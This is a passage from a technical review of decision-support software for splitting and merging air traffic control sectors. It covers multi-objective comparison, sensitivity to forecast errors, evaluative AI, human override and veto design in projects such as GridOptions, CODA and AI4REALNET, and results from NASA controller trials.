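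A weighted score can also miss good compromises. For example, suppose three layouts are rated from 0 to 10 for balanced workload and for few handovers. One is rated 10 and 0, another 0 and 10, and the third 4 and 4. All three are on the Pareto front. If the weights add up to 1, the third layout's weighted score is always 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5. The compromise therefore never ranks first, whatever the weights, though a supervisor might well prefer it.

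Showing the whole front solves this problem only when there are few objectives, because each added objective means fewer designs can be ruled out. If 100 designs had random, unrelated scores, about 5 would be on the front with two objectives, 14 with three, 28 with four and 59 with six. Real objectives are related, so the numbers would differ, but a supervisor with ten minutes cannot compare dozens of designs on six measures.

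Some objectives can become limits. If three teams are on shift, the program should discard every plan that needs four. It can then group similar layouts and show one from each group. This shortens the list, but the limits and the grouping are choices that affect what the supervisor sees. The supervisor should therefore be able to look up the options left out.

### Testing an option against a wrong forecast

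Two plans that look equally safe under one forecast can differ when the forecast changes. In the six-block example, both designs keep each sector under 40 minutes of work an hour. Block A's forecast is 14 minutes, and the table shows what happens if that figure is wrong by 20% while everything else stays the same.

| | ABC and DEF | ABD and CEF |
|---|---|---|
| Busiest sector, A 20% lower | 34.2 min | 39.5 min |
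| Busiest sector, as forecast | 37 min | 39.5 min |
| Busiest sector, A 20% higher | 39.8 min | 42.3 min |
| Rise in A that reaches the limit | 21% | 4% |

The last row is probably the most useful to a supervisor, who may know that flights arrive in A when storms close another route. A display could show each sector's workload as a bar, with a line at 40 and a thinner bar for the range. A label beside ABD and CEF could read "over the limit if A rises by more than 4%". The program can find this block by testing each one in turn, so the supervisor doesn't have to guess.

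Separate ranges can be misleading, though. The busiest sector has between 34.2 and 39.8 minutes of work in ABC and DEF, and between 39.5 and 42.3 in the other design. ABC and DEF has the lower peak throughout, because the same change in A affects both designs, but the slight overlap between the ranges might suggest that either could turn out better. The display should compare the designs under the same conditions and show how often each one does better.

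The test can also be incomplete, because the table changes A's workload but not the traffic crossing its borders. If A is busier because it has 20% more flights, crossings between A and D would probably rise too, from 3 an hour to 3.6. Each crossing adds half a minute to both sectors, so the ABC sector would reach 40.1 minutes and just exceed the limit. A supervisor should therefore not rely on a margin of 0.2 minutes.

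A what-if tool lets the user change an assumption and recalculate. A supervisor might make a group of flights ten minutes late, close a route or delay the arrival of the second team. This helps when the supervisor knows something the forecast doesn't include. But every recalculation uses the same workload model, so a model that omits pilots' calls about turbulence will also omit them from a storm scenario.

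### Evidence instead of a verdict

Even a good comparison can steer people if one option is labelled "recommended". Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes "evaluative AI". The software may narrow the options to a manageable number, but it does not have to pick one. The person chooses an option to examine, which can be their own, and the software gives the evidence for and against it. Ordinary explanations mostly justify the machine's choice, so they help less when someone has a different plan in mind.

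Suppose a supervisor wants to keep ABD and CEF open. Keeping this layout avoids moving aircraft between teams, and the two workloads are equal, but it has nine more crossings an hour than ABC and DEF, and a 4% rise in A would overload a sector. The supervisor might still keep it for another 20 minutes if traffic is about to fall, and would know to watch for a rise in A.

Miller recommends this approach for important, infrequent decisions when the person has time to explore. It therefore suits sector design well, boundary changes planned several hours ahead fairly well, and decisions in the last ten minutes before a split much less well. He also accepts that evaluating evidence is likely to take more mental effort than following a recommendation, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

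Experiments have given mixed results:

- Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that people made more accurate decisions with evidence than with recommendations or with explanations alone. They relied less on the AI, although they were slightly more likely to ignore it when it was right.
- Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people to estimate whether strangers earned more than the median income. Letting them open evidence for and against did not significantly improve their estimates, and they took about ten seconds longer per case than people with no help. Only 63% of them opened both sides of the evidence every time.
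- Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people word puzzles and an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same with every design. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said yes, while those who only explored the evidence kept roughly the same standard as people working alone.

The Benk and Miller result is the most relevant to approving sectors. Two displays could lead to the same number of mistakes, with one producing more wrong approvals and the other more wrong rejections. Wrongly rejecting a new layout usually leaves a familiar one in place, while wrongly approving the new one may overload a team. Participants took 48.5 seconds per puzzle with the evidence-only design, compared with 28.9 with a plain recommendation, but an extra 20 seconds would matter little for most sector decisions. However, none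 of these participants were controllers, and a word puzzle has a right answer, which a sector plan may not.

*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for using formal models of argument. With these models, software could work out how competing pieces of evidence affect each option, and people could challenge that evidence.

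According to TU Delft (2024), EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre introduced a tool called LORD in March 2024 that shows controllers the full range of safe and unsafe actions for an aircraft. A sector display could do something similar for a small problem such as the six blocks, showing all 15 connected designs and highlighting the two within the workload limit. It would need filters to handle the 285 configurations in the Madrid scheduling test.

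### GridOptions, a working comparison

The closest control-room example of these ideas is GridOptions, a tool that the Dutch high-voltage grid operator TenneT uses to prevent power lines from overloading. Operators can often redirect power by changing connections at substations, and the tool plans those changes for the next day. Its plans resemble opening schedules, because each one lists which network layout to use at each time.

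*GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes the first version of the program, which covered nine substations and scored plans on five objectives. Two measured the load on the lines, in normal operation and after a failure. The other three measured how complicated the plan was, including how often operators had to switch and how many connections they changed each time. The program tried many sets of weights for the objectives, kept the best few plans for each set, and added plans that used one layout all day. It then grouped the plans by the substations they used and picked representatives from each group, leaving about 20 to 30.

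That was still too many plans, because operators had to understand each unfamiliar one thoroughly before using it, and a new set every day risked overwhelming them. The calculations were also slow. TenneT therefore began with a fixed shortlist, which the developers review with operators and update perhaps once a month. Each day, the tool recalculates how the plans on the shortlist would perform. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) works on better ways to compute such plans, using four objectives from GridOptions, but faster computing would not give operators more time to learn the plans.

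The dashboard shows a table with a row of hourly figures for each plan. Yellow and red mark the hours when loads pass a warning threshold. Operators start with the default plan, find the overloaded hours and only then bring up alternatives. They can also open more detailed tables and a drawing of the switches involved. Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often cut the load on congested lines by 10–20%.

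*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with all eight senior operators who use the tool. All of them finished the set tasks, with an average success score of 90 out of 100. Three operators also rated the tool's usability, at 91.7 on average, and reported almost no workload. The researchers had picked two of those three because they did especially well on the tasks. The average trust score was lower, at 69. The test included no poor plans from the AI, so it can't show whether operators would catch one.

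The shortlist would also work well for merging and splitting sectors. A centre could keep a small set of approved configurations that its controllers know, and let the software update the predicted load, handovers and delay for each. Starting with the present layout and its problems would suit a supervisor too. Treating a plan's complexity as an objective makes sense in both settings, because people have to carry out the plan.

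Other parts of GridOptions apply less well to sector design. Its users work on the plan the evening before and can wait about an hour for results. Engineers can calculate the load on a power line from physical laws, while a controller's workload has to be estimated using disputed measures. A sector change can also move aircraft from one controller's responsibility to another's, but a grid change involves no such transfer, so the tool has no equivalent of handovers or a team's briefing.

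*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as evaluative AI because it presents the advantages and disadvantages of several plans. The paper acknowledges, though, that operators cannot enter their own plan and compare it with the tool's, an ability central to Miller's idea. It also says that the tool still needs measures of uncertainty. A sector display would need both features from the start, because traffic forecasts go wrong quickly and supervisors know a lot about their own staff.

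### Explanations for flow managers

Two European projects have worked on explanations for the people who balance traffic against capacity. TAPAS built a tool that finds sectors expected to exceed 110% of capacity and proposes ground delays or lower cruising levels to fix them. It does not propose new sectors. Valle, Lema and colleagues report a three-day trial with operational staff from the Spanish provider ENAIRE, using some of the busiest 2019 traffic at the Madrid centre, in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*.

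The tool explained each flight's delay with a decision tree, which showed the factors that supported the decision and those that favoured a different one. The tree came from a simpler model trained to imitate the neural network that made the decisions. Where the simpler model imitates the network poorly, the explanation can be easy to follow but wrong about the network, so developers need to measure how often the two models agree.

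Participants found the explanations appropriate but sometimes hard to reach, and thought the tool showed too much. It could display every step of the calculation, which they expected to help in training and certification but not during operations. They wanted to see the effect on each sector instead of each flight, along with simple figures such as the delay saved and the number of flights affected. These requests apply directly to sector proposals, since a supervisor is responsible for sectors, not individual flights.

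Some solutions covered several sectors, and participants had to accept all the measures or none. Before the supervisor tries to change such a plan, the display should show which parts depend on each other. Participants also said they could work with more automation and few explanations if the tool proved effective over time. They already trust EUROCONTROL's algorithm for allocating delays without seeing how it works, but they have long experience of its results. They would not have that experience with a new sector design program.

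ASTRA, the project that predicts complex clusters of traffic an hour ahead, also suggests changes to flights rather than to sectors. *AI-Enabled Tactical FMP Hotspot Prediction and Resolution (ASTRA)* (2025) describes a list of measures ranked by how much they reduce complexity and by the system's confidence that they will work. The planned explanations would show each measure's effect on the overall complexity score and on the factors behind it. A map would show the expected traffic with and without the measure. For a change of altitude, the display might also show when other aircraft would occupy nearby levels.

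According to CORDIS, the program ranks its actions by probability as an aid to interpretation. In reinforcement learning, such a probability usually measures how strongly the program prefers an action. Unless someone has checked the figures against results, an action rated 80% will not necessarily work 80% of the time, though a flow manager could easily read it that way.

Experts who reviewed the ASTRA concept agreed that flow managers would not have to guess why the software preferred one measure if it displayed the reasons. One doubted that the explanations would be understandable. The experts also warned that fixing one area can create a problem in another, so a display should include the neighbouring sectors. These opinions about a design do not measure how well the explanations work. The map with and without the measure would be easy to adapt to sector design by showing the same traffic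 under the present and proposed boundaries.

### Matching a controller's own style

People may also accept advice more readily when it resembles what they would have done, a match researchers call strategic conformance. Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested this in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (2013) with 16 professional controllers who had to keep aircraft apart in a simulator. According to Leonardo Times, half the suggestions were disguised replays of the controller's own earlier solutions, and the rest were a colleague's different but workable solutions to the same conflicts. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more and responded to them faster.

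TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* reports that controllers rejected 61 of the 256 replays of their own work, or 23.8%. The controllers may have been inconsistent over time. Westin, Borst and Hilburn's *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors* describes a follow-up with 14 controllers that tested this explanation and two others, a bias against advice that seems to come from a machine and the way the interface presents the advice. In a separate experiment with nine trainees, *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016) found higher acceptance of advice that matched the trainees' own approach, but the effect was not statistically significant.

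The later MAHALO project compared advice based on the individual controller, advice based on the group, and advice from a program that ignored controllers' preferences. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, analyses results from 32 of the 34 controllers recruited in Italy and Sweden. Each suggestion came with one of three levels of explanation: a line showing the new heading, a diagram of the headings to avoid, or the diagram with a written reason.

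The type of advice affected how often controllers accepted it, how much they agreed with it and how they resolved the conflicts. Controllers responded better to the optimised advice when it left about as much distance between aircraft as they preferred. Matching a single visible preference may therefore matter more than copying someone's whole style. In sector design, that preference might be how early to split a sector or how much spare capacity to keep, and a supervisor could set it.

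Learning a full personal style would be harder. Each MAHALO controller solved 36 conflicts in training, too few for the individual models to work properly. The researchers instead built the personal advice from patterns they found in each controller's solutions. Supervisors make far fewer comparable decisions, because traffic, staff and weather keep changing.

Conflict resolution also differs from sector planning because a controller who accepts a new heading usually carries it out personally, while a supervisor who accepts a sector plan gives it to several teams. A proposal that matches the supervisor's habits may not suit those teams, and it may repeat those habits when the traffic requires a different plan.

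## Steering, rejecting and replacing a proposal

A supervisor who dislikes a proposed split can refuse it or, depending on the software, pick another option, change the priorities, protect a boundary, redraw the map or turn the tool off. The stronger kinds of input need more checking because they can create sectors that nobody has examined. The table lists the kinds of input from weakest to strongest.

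| Human input | What the software recomputes | What needs checking again |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Workload under the latest forecast | Workload limits, and whether the team is still free |
| Reject | Workload of the sectors that stay open | Whether any of them will go over its limit |
| Choose another option | That option's workload under the latest forecast | The same points as for accepting |
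| Change the weights | The ranking, and usually the search | Whether the new first choice obeys every rule |
| Fix a boundary or forbid a merge | The search, with an extra constraint | Whether any design still obeys every rule |
| Edit the map by hand | Workload and handovers in the edited sectors, and the later schedule | Shape, time in sector, qualifications and the next configuration change |
| Switch the tool off | Nothing | Which accepted changes are pending, and which plan staff will follow |

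### From a refusal to a redrawn map

Accepting a proposal unchanged still requires a new calculation, because the forecast behind it may be out of date. If the software made the proposal at 13:15 and the supervisor accepts it at 13:40, the forecast is 25 minutes old. Rejecting a proposal also requires a new calculation, because the present sectors stay open and may become overloaded. In the six-block example, one sector cannot handle the whole region, so a supervisor who rejects every split has to restrict traffic instead.

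Changing the weights is quick if the software already has a varied set of options and only has to rank them again, but a new search may find a better design for the new weights. Weights also affect only what the formula measures. If the formula has no term for crossing points near a boundary, changing α will not move the boundary away from a crossing point.

A constraint is more precise. In a mixed-integer program, xᵢₖ = xⱼₖ for every sector k keeps blocks i and j in the same sector, and xᵢₖ + xⱼₖ ≤ 1 for every k keeps them apart. Suppose two busy routes cross on the border between B and E, so the supervisor requires those blocks to share a sector. Neither of the two designs within the workload limit does this. The best two-sector design that does is AD and BCEF, which exceeds the limit because its busier sector has 48 minutes of work.

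With a third team, the only design that works is AD, BE and CF, with 28, 38 and 26 minutes of work. The total is 92 minutes, compared with 70 for ABC and DEF, because more flights cross a boundary. The supervisor needs to see that meeting the request takes one more team and 22 more minutes of work an hour. A "no solution" message would hide this, and a program that dropped the constraint without warning would be worse.

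Editing by hand gives the supervisor the most freedom, but also the most room for error. Suppose the supervisor thinks ABC is too busy at 37 minutes of work and drags C into the other sector. AB then has 33 minutes, but CDEF has 45, because the boundary now cuts the busy flow between B and C. On a larger map, moving one block between two sectors changes only those two workloads under this formula. Controllers in a third sector next to the block also need to know about the move, because they will exchange the same flights with a different team.

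The software also has to check that each edited sector is still connected and that flights stay in it long enough. Flener and Pearson list other costs that an edit can change, including the number of points where traffic enters the sectors and the cost of moving from the old layout. An edit can also affect later hours. Under the SMARTS scheduling rules, a hand-drawn layout at 14:00 can rule out the configuration planned for 15:00 if the two share too few sectors.

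After an edit, the optimiser should keep the edited part fixed until the user releases it. Otherwise it may move block C straight back, because its formula gives the old position a better score. A tool could use both SMARTS methods from Lui and colleagues, with the heuristic quickly repairing the rest of the layout and the exact solver searching for a better one. The heuristic would first need a rule that stops it from moving blocks the user has fixed.

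When the tool is switched off, people follow the last agreed opening schedule, so they need a copy that doesn't depend on the tool. They also need a rule, agreed in advance, for changes already accepted. If the supervisor accepts a split for 14:00 and turns the tool off at 13:50, the new team may already be at its desk. The least confusing rule is probably to keep accepted changes unless someone cancels them, and to drop all other proposals.

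### The AI4REALNET sectorisation assistant

The AI4REALNET project has planned an assistant that people could steer in some of these ways. According to Mussi and colleagues, it would recommend how to split a sector, with the new sectors side by side, one above the other, or in a combination of the two. The aim is to balance controllers' workload while keeping traffic safe and efficient. The operator could "nudge" a recommendation in a better direction.

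A small change to a proposed boundary can matter. Suppose 30 flights an hour use a busy sector, 24 cruising straight through and six climbing. A side-by-side split across the main flow could add 30 handovers an hour, while a stacked split adds only six. At 28 seconds per handover, the receiving team would spend 14 minutes an hour on them with the side-by-side split and just under three with the stacked one. But the six climbing flights need the most attention, and with the stacked split their handovers come in the middle of the climb. A supervisor who knows where those climbs usually end might raise the boundary by 2,000 feet so that most climbs end below it.

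The assistant would work at several levels of automation, and at the highest it could split a sector itself. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, which reports the project's progress to September 2025, lists three levels for the project as a whole: full human control, learning by humans and AI together, and full control by trustworthy AI. An assistant that splits sectors without waiting for approval is not human-in-the-loop in the strict sense.

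European plans cover a similar range. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap* describes automation that handles flights within a predefined scope, with a person supervising when a situation becomes too complex. The roadmap matches its automation levels to six levels of AI defined by EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, according to how much agency and oversight people keep.

The weakness of this arrangement is that people get the work back when it is hardest. A line of storms that takes traffic outside the software's scope will also bring the supervisor more phone calls. An early warning would help. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a power-grid design by Marot and colleagues in which the software alerts operators in advance when it has low confidence in its own actions. For a sector change, the warning would have to come early enough to find and brief a team.

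### Searching with a person's rankings

According to CORDIS, AI4REALNET has also worked on interactive evolutionary optimisation for sectors, using CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). This algorithm searches for a good list of numbers by trying small random variations and favouring the directions that improve the result. In sector design, the numbers could be the positions of the boundary's corners.

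Take a region 100 nautical miles wide, divided by one straight boundary from north to south. Two numbers describe the boundary: how far its northern and southern ends are from the western edge. The search starts with both ends at 50 miles, and works as follows:

1. Sample a few candidates at random around the current average, here with a typical spread of 10 miles at each end.
2. Rank the candidates from best to worst.
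3. Move the average towards the best ones.
4. Reshape the spread, so that the next candidates vary more in directions that produced good results.
5. Repeat until the user is satisfied or the time runs out.

Ordinarily a formula does the ranking in the second step. In the interactive version, a person does it. Suppose a supervisor ranks four candidates like this:

| Candidate | Northern end | Southern end | Rank |
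|---|---|---|---|
| P | 57 miles | 61 miles | 1 |
| Q | 44 miles | 58 miles | 2 |
| R | 52 miles | 41 miles | 3 |
| S | 39 miles | 47 miles | 4 |

The algorithm keeps the better half and gives the first more weight, say 0.8 for P and 0.2 for Q. The new average is 54.4 miles at the northern end and 60.4 at the southern end. A matrix C describes the spread, and a simplified version of its update is:

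C_new = (1 − c)C + c(0.8 y_P y_Pᵀ + 0.2 y_Q y_Qᵀ)

Here y_P and y_Q are the steps from the old average to P and Q, and c is the learning rate. Both good candidates moved the southern end a long way east but differed in how they moved the northern end. So with c at 0.2, the spread grows slightly in the south, to 10.1 miles, and shrinks in the north, to 9.4 miles. The two ends also become slightly more likely to move in the same direction. The full algorithm also adjusts the overall step size and uses the path of the average over several rounds.

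Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, point out that CMA-ES suits human feedback because it needs only a ranking of the candidates. The supervisor doesn't have to give them numerical scores. The method also needs no labelled data set, because the supervisor provides the necessary judgement by ranking the candidates for the current traffic. However, the result reflects one person's judgement of that traffic, so it may not apply to tomorrow's traffic or to a colleague.

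The software can use a supervisor's edit in two ways. If the supervisor drags both ends of the boundary to 60 miles, the software can add that layout to the candidates and rank it first, which pulls the average towards it. Or it can fix one end at 60 miles and keep searching for the best position of the other. The supervisor should be able to choose between these, depending on whether the edit is a rough suggestion or an exact requirement.

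The software should remove layouts that break a workload limit or a hard geometric rule before anyone ranks them. Otherwise, people can easily rank a tidy map first without noticing that one of its sectors is overloaded.

### How many rounds a busy person can give

AutoSec's evolutionary search produces up to 80,000 candidates in a run, but a supervisor might be able to judge only a few dozen. CMA-ES usually produces 4 + 3 ln n candidates per round, rounded down, where n is the number of values to find. Ten movable corners have 20 coordinates, so each round has 12 candidates. If the supervisor spends 15 seconds on each, a round takes three minutes, and ten minutes allows three rounds.

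Three rounds can move the average to a useful place, but the algorithm learns little from them about the best directions. Its usual learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of coordinates. Even in the two-number example, one round changed the spread by less than a mile.

People also rank similar options unreliably. Dennler and colleagues use a standard model of choice, in which the probability of picking option i from a set is:

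P(i) = e^(Rᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(Rⱼ)

R is how much the person values each option. If two layouts differ in value by 2, the person picks the better one about 88% of the time. If they differ by 0.1, this falls to 52%, close to chance. CMA-ES tends to sample candidates close to its current average, so many of the comparisons can be between layouts the person values almost equally.

To reduce this problem, Dennler and colleagues draw a larger sample, group it into clusters and show the user only the centre of each cluster. In their experiments, people taught a robot arm to hand over objects and taught a small social robot to express states through gestures. The method worked well even when rankings were inconsistent, and the non-expert participants preferred it to the alternatives.

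Dennler and colleagues also explain why asking only the most informative questions can put people off. Once the program has a close estimate of what a user wants, the most informative options are ones the user finds mediocre, so the user sees no progress even though the estimate is improving. A supervisor with other work to do would probably stop answering.

Another way to save rounds is to let the computer do more between them. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes a system in which the user picks promising candidates and then chooses an ordinary evolutionary step, a search for behaviour that differs from what the user has seen, or optimisation towards a numerical goal. A sector design tool could offer the last two as buttons labelled "show me something different" and "improve this one".

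The supervisor could steer the weights instead of the corners. With three weights, the standard formula gives seven candidates per round. A conventional solver would turn each set of weights into a complete layout that obeys the rules, though different sets might produce the same layout. This seems to suit a control room better than asking someone to judge 20 coordinates.

The robot experiments are encouraging evidence for the search method, but weaker evidence that people can rank sectors reliably. A person can judge how well a robot hands over a cup by taking the cup, but can't tell how a sector will feel to work by looking at its outline for 15 seconds. Interactive CMA-ES therefore looks most useful for sectors designed months before they are used, when designers have time to run a simulation between rounds of ranking. CORDIS says AI4REALNET's version offers transparency and control, but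 reports no results from controllers using it.

### CODA's rules for delegation

CODA (Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant), a SESAR project that ran until February 2026, studied when software should take over routine tasks from a sector controller. Its software estimates how busy and tired the controller is, now and in the near future, and adjusts how much help it gives. The SESAR Joint Undertaking says the assistant might also request a sector split.

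*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes three modes, each with an "authority contract" that sets out who may act and what silence means.

| Mode | What the software does | What the controller does | If the controller does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors and informs | Assigns every task | Nothing changes |
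| Proactive-Light | Recommends taking a task | Approves or rejects | The controller keeps the task |
| Proactive-Strong | Starts to take a task and gives notice | Can veto it or take it back | The software takes the task |

The contracts cover only routine support, such as a pending change of transponder code. Whether a task qualifies depends on the situation as well as the type of task. A speed change that smooths the flow may qualify, but the same change made to keep two aircraft apart does not. Any flight in a suspected conflict stays with the controller.

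#### How the software chooses a mode

The software rates traffic, task load and the controller's need for support as low, medium or high, scored 1 to 3. It does this for the present and for the near future, and combines the two:

S_X = w_c X_c + w_p X_p

X is the factor being scored, c and p stand for current and predicted, and the two weights add up to 1. If traffic is medium now and predicted to be high, equal weights give it a score of 2.5. The highest of the three scores decides the mode.

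The software moves up a mode only when the score stays above a threshold for a minimum time, and moves back down only when the score stays below a lower threshold. Suppose the thresholds for entering and leaving Proactive-Strong are 2.5 and 2. A score that wavers between 2.2 and 2.6 could trigger the mode once but would not keep turning it on and off. Proactive-Strong also requires a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state. Without one, the software can recommend help but cannot start taking tasks.

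Because the formula uses the highest score, a controller with light traffic and few tasks but a high need for support would score 3, enough for Proactive-Strong. But elsewhere Veyrié and colleagues describe mental state as supporting such a change when traffic or task load also shows demand. Their description seems safer than the formula, since taking work from a tired and underused controller could make lapses more likely.

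Six ratings with three levels each give 729 combinations, too many for anyone to learn. The designers therefore also built a decision tree that reaches an answer in at most four steps. These steps also provide a short explanation, for example that the software is offering more help because it predicts heavy traffic. The designers collected 215 judgements from project partners, students and expert controllers to see whether people found such rules plausible.

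#### What controllers changed, and what the trial found

Eight experienced controllers, all instructors at the French civil aviation school ENAC, took part in one or more of three design workshops. The early design gave the controller five seconds to veto a task. In the last workshop, the two controllers present said this was much too short, and that 10 seconds would be better and 15 better still. They also wanted to be able to take a task back at any time before the software had started it, and to see changes coming five or six minutes ahead. Two controllers are too few to establish the right number of seconds, but their objection is plausible because a single radio call may take five seconds.

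Bonelli (2025), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, reports a simulation with four controllers in Madrid in March 2025. The prototype assigned whole flights to an AI assistant. At one setting, the controller had to approve the assignment. At the other, it was automatic, but the controller could take flights back. Vigilance and awareness of the traffic improved, while stress, fatigue and the number of conflicts at peak times fell. Mental workload did not change significantly, which Bonelli attributes to controllers having to learn the system and monitor the aircraft it was handling.

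The trial found no measurable effect on the number of flights handled or on cost efficiency. It involved four controllers and lasted one week, so the benefits are promising at best. The software predicted workload and fatigue reasonably well but stress and vigilance less accurately, which supports the rule that limits automation when the estimate is doubtful.

A sector split would fail CODA's tests for delegation, which require a task to have limited consequences, be reversible and have no direct effect on the separation of aircraft. A split changes who is responsible for separating every aircraft on one side of a line. In Proactive-Strong mode, a sector tool could still prepare for the split by alerting the standby team, drafting the message to neighbouring sectors and calculating the transition, but the supervisor would have to approve the new boundary before it took effect.

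### Refusing a change in time

CODA's controllers asked for a few seconds to veto a single task, but the deadline for deciding on a sector change has to fall many minutes before the change. In the earlier example, a sector has to open at 14:00 and the decision is due by 13:45. If a proper review takes ten minutes, the proposal has to arrive by 13:35. One that arrives at 13:43 leaves only two minutes for review, so the software should withdraw it and look for a later opening.

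If nobody answers a proposal, the software should usually keep the present sectors, because a new sector needs a team that someone has to send. This default is safe only while the workload in the present sectors stays within the limit. If the forecast shows an overload, the software should alert a second person, such as the flow manager, before the deadline so that they can prepare a traffic restriction. The display should state what will happen if nobody answers. Veyrié and colleagues include this among the questions that CODA's explanations have to cover.

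A new configuration is easy to reverse until the first aircraft is handed over. After that, returning to the previous configuration is a second sector change, with its own briefing and handovers. If eight aircraft have moved, taking them back takes the receiving team nearly four minutes at 28 seconds each, probably while it is already busy. The software should therefore keep the old configuration ready for a stated period and update its predicted workload. The teams needed to staff it must also remain available, because a three-team configuration can't be restored if one team has gone home.

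A refusal can also be meaningless if there aren't enough controllers to act on it. Suppose the plan merges two sectors at 22:00 because one team's shift ends then. The supervisor can reject the merge on the screen, but nobody will be there to work the second sector. Either the roster needs enough spare controllers to allow for refusals, or the software has to present the proposal hours earlier, while the supervisor can still arrange cover.

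Rejecting a proposal should not count against a supervisor. A rejected merge uses staff time and a rejected split may cause delay. A manager can see both the next morning, but cannot see an overload that the rejection prevented. If managers rank supervisors by delay, or by how often they follow the software, supervisors have a career incentive to accept proposals even when rejecting them would be safer for the traffic.

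### Recording the reasons

CODA's prototype records vetoes and reclaimed tasks in a log, and its designers want each mode change to be traceable to the factor that caused it. A similar log for sector proposals would hold the proposal, the forecast, the available staff, the decision and the time. Adding the supervisor's reason would help with fixing problems and retraining the software, because it would show whether the problem lay in the roster ("no qualified team") or the design ("crossing point too close to the boundary").

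Controllers and supervisors have reason to be wary of the log. A manager could use it to compare individuals, or an investigator could judge a refusal in hindsight after an incident. Removing names gives little protection, because the roster shows who was in charge at any given time. Under the just culture principle in European aviation law, staff are not punished for honest decisions in line with their training, but this does not cover gross negligence or wilful violations. A log of ordinary refusals needs similar protection, because most of them will have nothing to do with an incident.

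Data on mental state are even more sensitive. CODA's *Operational services and environment description (OSED)* (2024) assumes that real-time assessment of controllers' mental states is allowed. An employer and its staff would have to agree on that first. In the last workshop, the controllers preferred a simple fatigue warning to constant detail, and also suggested alerting the supervisor to overload or fatigue. Such an alert could get a controller a break, but it would also disclose their mental state to their boss.

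Veyrié and colleagues describe their rating as a sign that someone needs support, and expressly not as a judgement of fitness for duty. They also caution that bodily signals such as heart rate change for many other reasons. Someone reading a stored entry such as "high strain, 14:10" a year later could miss that caution. There is a good case for using such estimates in the moment and leaving them out of the override log.

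If the software requires an explanation only for refusals, refusing takes more effort than accepting, which gives a busy supervisor another incentive to accept. A fairer system would record the supervisor's decision first, then ask for reasons in a random sample of both acceptances and refusals. It could offer a short list of reasons, a space for comments and the option to give no reason.

The log could also be useful to supervisors. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest that AI could show people the patterns in their own decisions, so that they notice their biases. A supervisor might learn, for example, that they reject late-evening merges far more often than early ones. Most people would rather find this out in private than at an appraisal, so the centre should decide who can see individual records, and how long to keep them, before it switches the log on.

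## What trials with controllers have found

In a simulation, researchers can run the same traffic through different sectors while controllers handle it. This can show how a rejected sector would have worked, information that a log of overrides does not contain.

A few small trials suggest that computed sectors can spread traffic better and that controllers can manage traffic in them. Only NASA's 2013 trial directly tested whether people could improve the software's proposals, and it found no clear gain. Accounts of these trials often fail to separate these three questions.

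| Trial | Main participants | Better traffic figures? | Could controllers work the sectors? | Did human review improve the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, 2009 | 4 controllers | Yes | Yes, with more workload | No test |
| NASA, 2010 | 4 planners and 8 controllers | Yes | Yes | No test |
| NASA, 2013 | 8 retired staff, planning only | No test | No test | No clear gain |
| Milan, published 2019 | 5 controllers | No figures | Yes | No test |

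### Moving a boundary on the radar screen

*A Human-in-the Loop Exploration of the Dynamic Airspace Configuration Concept* (Homola, Lee and colleagues) describes the procedure in NASA's 2009 simulation. A small window on each radar screen counted down to the next boundary change. Three minutes before the change, the new boundaries appeared over the current ones, along with the new sector numbers. Each controller then looked for aircraft that would be in another controller's sector after the change and offered them to that controller.

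An aircraft stayed with the first controller until the second accepted it, even if the boundary had already moved. Ideally, every aircraft was with the right controller when the countdown reached zero. Controllers also made "point outs", which alert a neighbour to an aircraft that will pass close to the boundary without crossing it. If a change looked demanding, the supervisor could send an assistant to help hand over the aircraft, then move the assistant to the receiving sector. The new sector numbers stayed on the screen for another minute.

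*Benefits and Feasibility of the Flexible Airspace Management Concept* (Lee, Brasil and colleagues, 2011) describes briefings in NASA's 2010 simulation that were much shorter than those a new team gets today. Controllers told each other only about aircraft that were off their planned paths or in conflict near a boundary. The software handed aircraft over automatically as they approached the boundary, though controllers often did it by hand to be safe. Pilots did not have to call the new controller. A centre without this automation would need more time for the same change.

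### Larger changes balanced traffic but added work

The four main participants in the 2009 simulation were three operations supervisors and a recently retired controller, all from centres other than Kansas City. Each worked one of four high-altitude Kansas City sectors. The researchers increased the traffic until two of the sectors held as many as 28 aircraft, above the limit of 22.

Three programs drew the new boundaries. One made small changes by moving thin slices of airspace between neighbouring sectors, one made medium changes by drawing sectors around clusters of flights, and one made large changes by using mixed-integer programming to group hexagonal cells. The participants worked 16 one-hour runs, four with fixed sectors and four with each size of change. The boundaries moved three times in each run with changes.

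| Average result | Fixed sectors | Small changes | Medium changes | Large changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace a sector gained at each change | – | 10% | 16% | 24% |
| Time above the aircraft limit | 14.6 min | 11.3 min | 10.5 min | 8.5 min |
| Time an aircraft spent in a sector | 7.7 min | 7.3 min | 7.1 min | 6.7 min |
| Handovers per run | 476 | 500 | 514 | 522 |
| Late handovers per run | 104 | 152 | 156 | 220 |
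| Workload, from 1 to 7 | 4.40 | 4.85 | 5.02 | 5.45 |
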